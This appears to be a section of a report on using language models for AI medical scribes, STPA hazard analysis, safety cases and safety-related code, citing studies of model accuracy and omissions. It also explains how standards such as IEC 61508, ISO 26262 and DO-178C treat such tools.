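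According to the Auditor General of Ontario, England's health service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only AI scribes registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as class I medical devices. Class I registration does not normally involve an independent test of accuracy, though the health service also sets clinical requirements for vendors.

The UK may move towards closer supervision. On 10 September 2026, an independent commission that the MHRA set up to advise the government published its recommendations. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) calls for "proportionate lifecycle regulation", which means oversight that matches the risk and continues throughout a product's life. According to its foreword, any technology must be backed by evidence of its benefits, safety and later consequences. A single approval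 would soon be out of date for a generative tool that its vendor keeps retuning.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, supported this approach the same day. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, agreed that developers, healthcare providers, regulators and professionals share responsibility for safety, with clear lines of accountability. She also welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors (how people actually use a device) during design and testing. HSSIB has opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals. Benneyworth says the technology is advancing quickly but its effects on patient safety are not fully understood.

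## Use in hazard analysis, safety cases and safety-related code

An infusion pump that delivers a drug ten times too fast can harm a patient even if the medication list is correct. The manufacturer has to find such hazards before the pump reaches a ward, design against them, and convince a regulator that the pump is safe. A language model can draft documents or code at every stage. But reviewers can't check a list of hazards against a recording, as they could with a clinical note, because the engineers are looking for dangers that nobody has written down yet.

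### Hazard analysis of an infusion pump

Hazard analysis is the search for conditions that could lead to an accident, and for ways to control them. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains her insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed, rather than with a broken part.

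For the pump, analysts would first list the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could cause them, such as too much drug, too little drug or air in the tube. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what. A nurse sets the flow rate, the pump's software runs the motor, and a hospital server sends the pump its table of maximum doses. For each command, the analysts ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "run the motor", the answers might be:

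| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The motor stays off while the patient needs a drug that keeps up blood pressure |
| Given when it is dangerous | The motor runs with air in the tube |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The motor starts before the nurse has confirmed the new rate |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The motor keeps running after the full dose |

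Analysts then look for the causes of each unsafe action and turn the action into a constraint that engineers can test, such as "the software must stop the motor within half a second of detecting air".

A model can draft something at every step. It can list the usual losses and hazards, since plenty of public text describes pumps, and it can turn a design description into a control structure. It is also well suited to the tedious work of filling in the four rows for every command and wording the constraints. It is much less likely to identify local practices, such as nurses on one ward silencing a particular alarm at night.

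If the model invents a hazard, such as the motor overheating in direct sunlight, a reviewer can check that row against the design and delete it. But if the model leaves the hospital server out of the control structure, the tables that follow will have no rows for the server's commands and will still look full, so nobody will ask what happens when the server sends last year's dose limits.

### Measurements of models doing hazard analysis

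*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early experiment in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3, answered 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. The questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could heat the water above 90 °C, each combined a command with one of STPA's standard phrases. The two researchers, both experienced in STPA, classified every word of the answers. Fifty answers (64%) contained some correct and useful text, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex.

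GPT-3 is far behind current models, so these rates are out of date, but the experiment's design is still instructive. Diemert and Weber told the model that no other dangerous events existed, because without that sentence it listed others, such as the water freezing. They also supplied the control structure and the questions themselves. The experiment therefore measured how often the model was wrong about a hazard that people had already named, and couldn't measure how many hazards the model would miss.

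According to *SAFARI* (2026), most of the studies that followed examined one system or one workflow. This benchmark instead tests how well several leading models describe and rate hazards, using real hazard analyses from the car industry. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability by the driver (1 to 3, where 3 is hardest to control). The sum of the ratings determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives level D (the strictest), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Ordinary code can add the ratings, but choosing them takes judgement. If a model rates controllability 2 where an expert would say 3, a brake failure that needs level D gets level C, and everything designed to prevent it inherits the weaker requirements.

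Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses ordinary code to set part of the analysis's structure. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague words ("adequate", "timely"), standards that aren't on a reference list, and claims that the analysis is complete. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until somebody fixes the error or records a reason for overriding the block.

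The team ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, so the depth of the analysis depends heavily on the model. The longer lists aren't necessarily better, and no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison. At five minutes per action, a reviewer would need about 15 hours to check 183 actions for one system.

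Tetteh and colleagues say their slots give "completeness by construction", but the slots are complete only relative to the control structure, which the model writes. Suppose the model lists 12 commands for the pump but omits the server, which has two commands. The tool then creates 48 slots instead of 56 and can report that all 48 are full. A smaller problem appeared in the tests, where one model's answers broke off in eight slots and the tool recorded these as "not applicable", with a trace in its log. That is better than crashing, but "not analysed" would be a safer label, because an engineer who reads only the table would assume that those slots had been analysed.

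The tool can also compare analyses from several models. An earlier version matched items by their identifiers and reported 100% disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. The current version counts two items as the same if they share at least 40% of their distinct words. Its match rate is still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning, so differences in wording may account for much of the disagreement it reports.

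The study also applies STPA to the tool itself, with the model, the checks, the voting step and the engineer among the controllers. The analysis found hazards such as unlogged calls to the model, results from two model versions mixed in one analysis, and a system description altered to steer the output. From these the team derived 21 rules for writing an analysis and eight for running the tool. They tested the rules on 20 requests that had not been used to write them, each designed to provoke a fault such as citing an invented standard. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 1.03 with no rules, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 rules. The share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%.

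That is a large effect for a change of instructions, but the team wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme. The test measured whether the model avoids bad habits in its answers, not whether it finds the hazards of a pump.

### Safety cases and the NASA survey

The pump's manufacturer might claim in its safety case that the pump never exceeds the set rate, and cite 3,000 tests. A defeater is a reason to doubt such an argument, for instance that every test used a fully charged battery. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so automatic drafting is appealing.

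In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined whether research supports these uses and found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to generate arguments, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of arguments into formal logic; some proposed more than one use. Only eight described any study of whether the idea works.

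Some of those studies tested models on notation, such as how many kinds of element a safety-case diagram has, which anyone can look up in an online manual. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half of them. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might have repeated them. They add that the examples were small and academic, and that matching a human list doesn't show that the list was good. They conclude that nobody had demonstrated efficacy.

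They also doubt that a model would save much effort. Most of the effort in a safety case goes into thinking, and a model that saves some typing may tempt people to cut the thinking short. Any fair comparison should also include simpler aids. If models have learned common patterns of defeaters, for example, somebody could put those patterns in a checklist for the engineers.

The survey's objections to the studies are about how researchers tested the models. They therefore still apply, even though models have improved a great deal since the survey appeared in May 2025.

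Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, replied that models can draft the documents in a safety case as long as developers restrict them to verifiable sources. Parasoft has a commercial interest in the answer, but the condition is sensible. A test at Idaho National Laboratory shows how hard it can be to meet. For *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) gave a Microsoft drafting tool the design documents for a nuclear test facility and a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool, which used GPT-4o and retrieval, then wrote the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis.

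The source documents limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The draft put the limit at 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the sources. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are used in other kinds of reactor. One reviewer had to correct a power of 600 megawatts in a chapter about a facility built for at most 20. The draft also lacked some material because the software that indexed the documents could not read tables or figures, where engineers tend to put their numbers.

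For one section of the chapter, the team gave the same prompt to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both got the leak rate right. GPT-5.2 scored 5 out of 5 for factual correctness but did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Claude described that system in detail and scored 5 on all four measures. This shows that a draft can get full marks for accuracy while omitting a major safety system, though a single section is very little evidence for ranking the models.

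The laboratory's specialists judged the GPT-4o chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that using the tool would halve the time needed to write the document. The report repeats this figure several times, once as "validated through SME [subject matter expert] review", but nobody timed the work with and without the tool. It is also not known whether the tool would still save time once someone had checked the draft for omissions.

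### Understanding, translation and a count of what is missing

Robin Bloomfield, a long-standing researcher on safety cases, took a more open view at the meeting where Graydon and Lehman presented their survey. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes the document from the understanding that people gain by struggling to write it. UK nuclear regulation treats a safety case as a way to show that understanding. If a model writes the pump's safety case and the engineers only approve it, the manufacturer might end up with a better document but less knowledge of its pump.

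In one of Bloomfield's small experiments, Google's Gemini Pro also translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form, so that software could reason about them. When the model translated them back, 101 matched the original directly, 148 kept its meaning with small differences, and 36 (13%) had changed or lost meaning. One claim about "internal and external non-nominal conditions" came back without the words "internal and external". Translating back doesn't catch every error. If the model turns a note that an assessment took place into a claim that the assessment is adequate, the return translation can repeat the mistake.

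In another experiment, he asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims about a digital protection system for reactors, and used the overlap between their lists to guess how many both had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging some and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch:

estimated total = (items on list 1 × items on list 2) / items on both

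Suppose two models each list 20 hazards for the pump and 13 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. The lists contain 27 different hazards, so about four are missing. From his own lists, Bloomfield estimated a total of around 70 defeaters, or around 30 when he used only the top 20. He calls the numbers speculative. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but models that learned from similar text tend to find and miss the same things. If 18 of the 20 hazards were on both lists, the estimate would be about 22, the same as the number found, and the engineers would conclude that nothing was missing. Bloomfield adds that the models found the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but not the defeater itself.

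### What checks on generated code can establish

A computer can check some properties of code completely. For example, a model might write a function that receives a requested flow rate and must return a rate no higher than the pump's limit of 100 ml an hour.

A 16-bit input has 65,536 possible values, which a computer can test in moments. Two such inputs have 4.3 billion combinations, which take 72 minutes at a million tests a second. Three would take about nine years. The behaviour of real pump software also depends on earlier events, such as an alarm two minutes ago. Most testing therefore covers only a sample. The section on testing describes the limits on what a sample can show, and they apply to generated code as they do to medication lists.

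Static analysis examines code without running it. It can find variables without a starting value, numbers too large for the memory set aside for them, and constructions that a safety coding standard forbids. Some analysers can guarantee that a class of fault, such as division by zero, is absent, but in doing so they raise false alarms. But if the model writes a limit of 1,000 instead of 100, the code can still be free of these faults, and an analyser that hasn't been given the intended limit will pass it.

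Formal proof can show that code meets a written specification for every possible input, but it doesn't show that the specification is adequate. For example, a drug pump function that always returns 0 satisfies the specification "The output never exceeds 100", but the pump would never deliver any drug. The engineer also has to specify that the function must return any valid request up to 100 unchanged.

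A model can also write the proof. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step against fixed rules and rejects any that doesn't follow, so a hallucinated step wastes time but does no harm. The remaining danger is mistranslating an English requirement into a formal one. Gemini changed or lost the meaning of 13% of Bloomfield's claims in a similar task, so a person who understands the pump should write or check the specification.

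None of these methods covers everything around the function. An invented software package, for example, needs the check against an approved list described earlier.

### How the standards treat a tool

Someone on a mailing list for safety engineers asked how to protect the public given the "inexorable" replacement of ordinary code by language models in safety-critical systems. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, answered that this didn't match the world he knew, in which standards govern such code. DO-178C applies to aircraft software, ISO 26262 to road vehicles, and IEC 61508 to industrial plants and many other systems. The question concerned models that run inside a product. When a model only helps write the product's code, the rules for development tools apply, and those rules depend on what happens to the tool's output.

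| Standard | How it sorts tools | What follows for a tool that writes code |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | T1 tools cannot affect the final program, T2 tools check it and may miss a fault, and T3 tools contribute to it | It is T3. The developer needs evidence that the tool meets its specification, or other measures that control its faults |
| ISO 26262 | By whether a tool error could affect safety, and how likely the process is to catch it | If later steps are very likely to catch its errors, it needs no qualification. Otherwise it does |
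| DO-178C | By whether the tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output | If the developer verifies all the output as the standard requires, it needs no qualification. Otherwise it does, most strictly where a failure would be catastrophic |

Qualification means gathering evidence that the tool itself is trustworthy. This is laborious but possible for a compiler, because its specification defines what it should produce from each valid input and its version stays fixed. A language model has no specification that defines which code is correct for each prompt. The supplier may also change the model, and the same prompt can produce different code at different times. Qualifying a language model as a trusted code generator therefore looks impractical at present.

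A manufacturer can avoid the problem by verifying everything the model writes, as it would a junior engineer's work. The exemption no longer applies if the manufacturer then uses the same model, in place of a person, to write the tests or review the code. The model is then also a verification tool, and the same wrong flow limit could appear in both the code and the test that should have caught it.

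*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) offers a rougher scheme for uses that these rules don't address, such as drafting requirements. It sorts uses into four risk classes based on their autonomy, in four levels from assistance to full automation, and the impact of an error, in three levels. Looking up documents falls in the lowest class, where ordinary quality management and a person's plausibility check are enough. Generating requirements or test cases is medium risk and needs explicit validation. Output that directly affects control logic or verification results can be high risk, which calls for comprehensive validation, a fallback, and a person who can step in at any time.

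The scheme is quick to apply, and it would stop a company from treating a meeting summary and a braking requirement alike. Its weak point is the comparison Otten and colleagues draw between the autonomy level and controllability in ISO 26262, meaning how far a person can still correct the error. A use that counts as "supervised" can still be hard to control. The developers who reviewed code with GPT-4's comments in front of them, for example, found few of the faults GPT-4 had missed.

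### Three positions on whether to allow it

The strictest position is to keep language models out of this work until they are shown to be fit for it. NASA's report, in a passage quoted by Digitpatrox, compares using them without such evidence to releasing a system that could kill people without first doing a safety analysis, which no responsible engineer would do. Graydon and Lehman anticipate the objection that nobody has put a bound on the errors of human analysts either, and answer that human error doesn't make automation good. The relevant question is how well the people and the model perform together, and nobody has measured that. Bloomfield also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use AI "for now", but expects that engineers may one day have to justify not using it.

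A more permissive view is that a model can be used like any other unqualified tool, provided competent people check its output before relying on it. Sinha Roy and colleagues take roughly this view, and plan to use their drafting tool on a real reactor test bed with experts reviewing the text. DO-178C supports the principle for code, but it also specifies what verification involves, including requirements-based tests and a measurement of which parts of the code those tests exercise. There are no equivalent requirements for how a specialist should review a drafted chapter.

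The remaining view is that a model may draft anything as long as its output must pass a deterministic checker to be accepted. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses checkable outputs and guardrails of this kind. This approach is attractive because the safety argument can rest on a small conventional program and need not depend on how often the model is wrong.

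The three sides disagree less about models than about verification. Each is thinking of work in which checking can, or can't, be complete and independent of the draft:

| Work | Can the check be complete? | Can it be independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that code meets a specification | Yes, for the specification as written | Yes, if a separate program checks the proof and people write the specification |
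| Tests of generated code | Only for small sets of inputs | Yes, if the tests come from the requirements and not from the code |
| Figures and citations in a safety case | Yes, for those that are there | Yes, against the original documents |
| List of hazards | No | Only if people make their own list before they see the model's |

The case for a ban is weak for the pump's flow limit. If a proof checker tests each version of the function against a sound specification, a model that writes ten wrong versions and one right one only causes delay. No program can check the list of hazards in this way, because it would need the complete list that the engineers are trying to write. People therefore have to review the list, and Siddique warns that an engineer who starts from the model's list may stop looking for hazards it left out.

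The manufacturer can still use a model to look for gaps after its engineers have completed the full hazard analysis themselves. A wrong suggestion would then take a few minutes to dismiss, and a right one could add something the engineers missed, such as a server with last year's dose limits.
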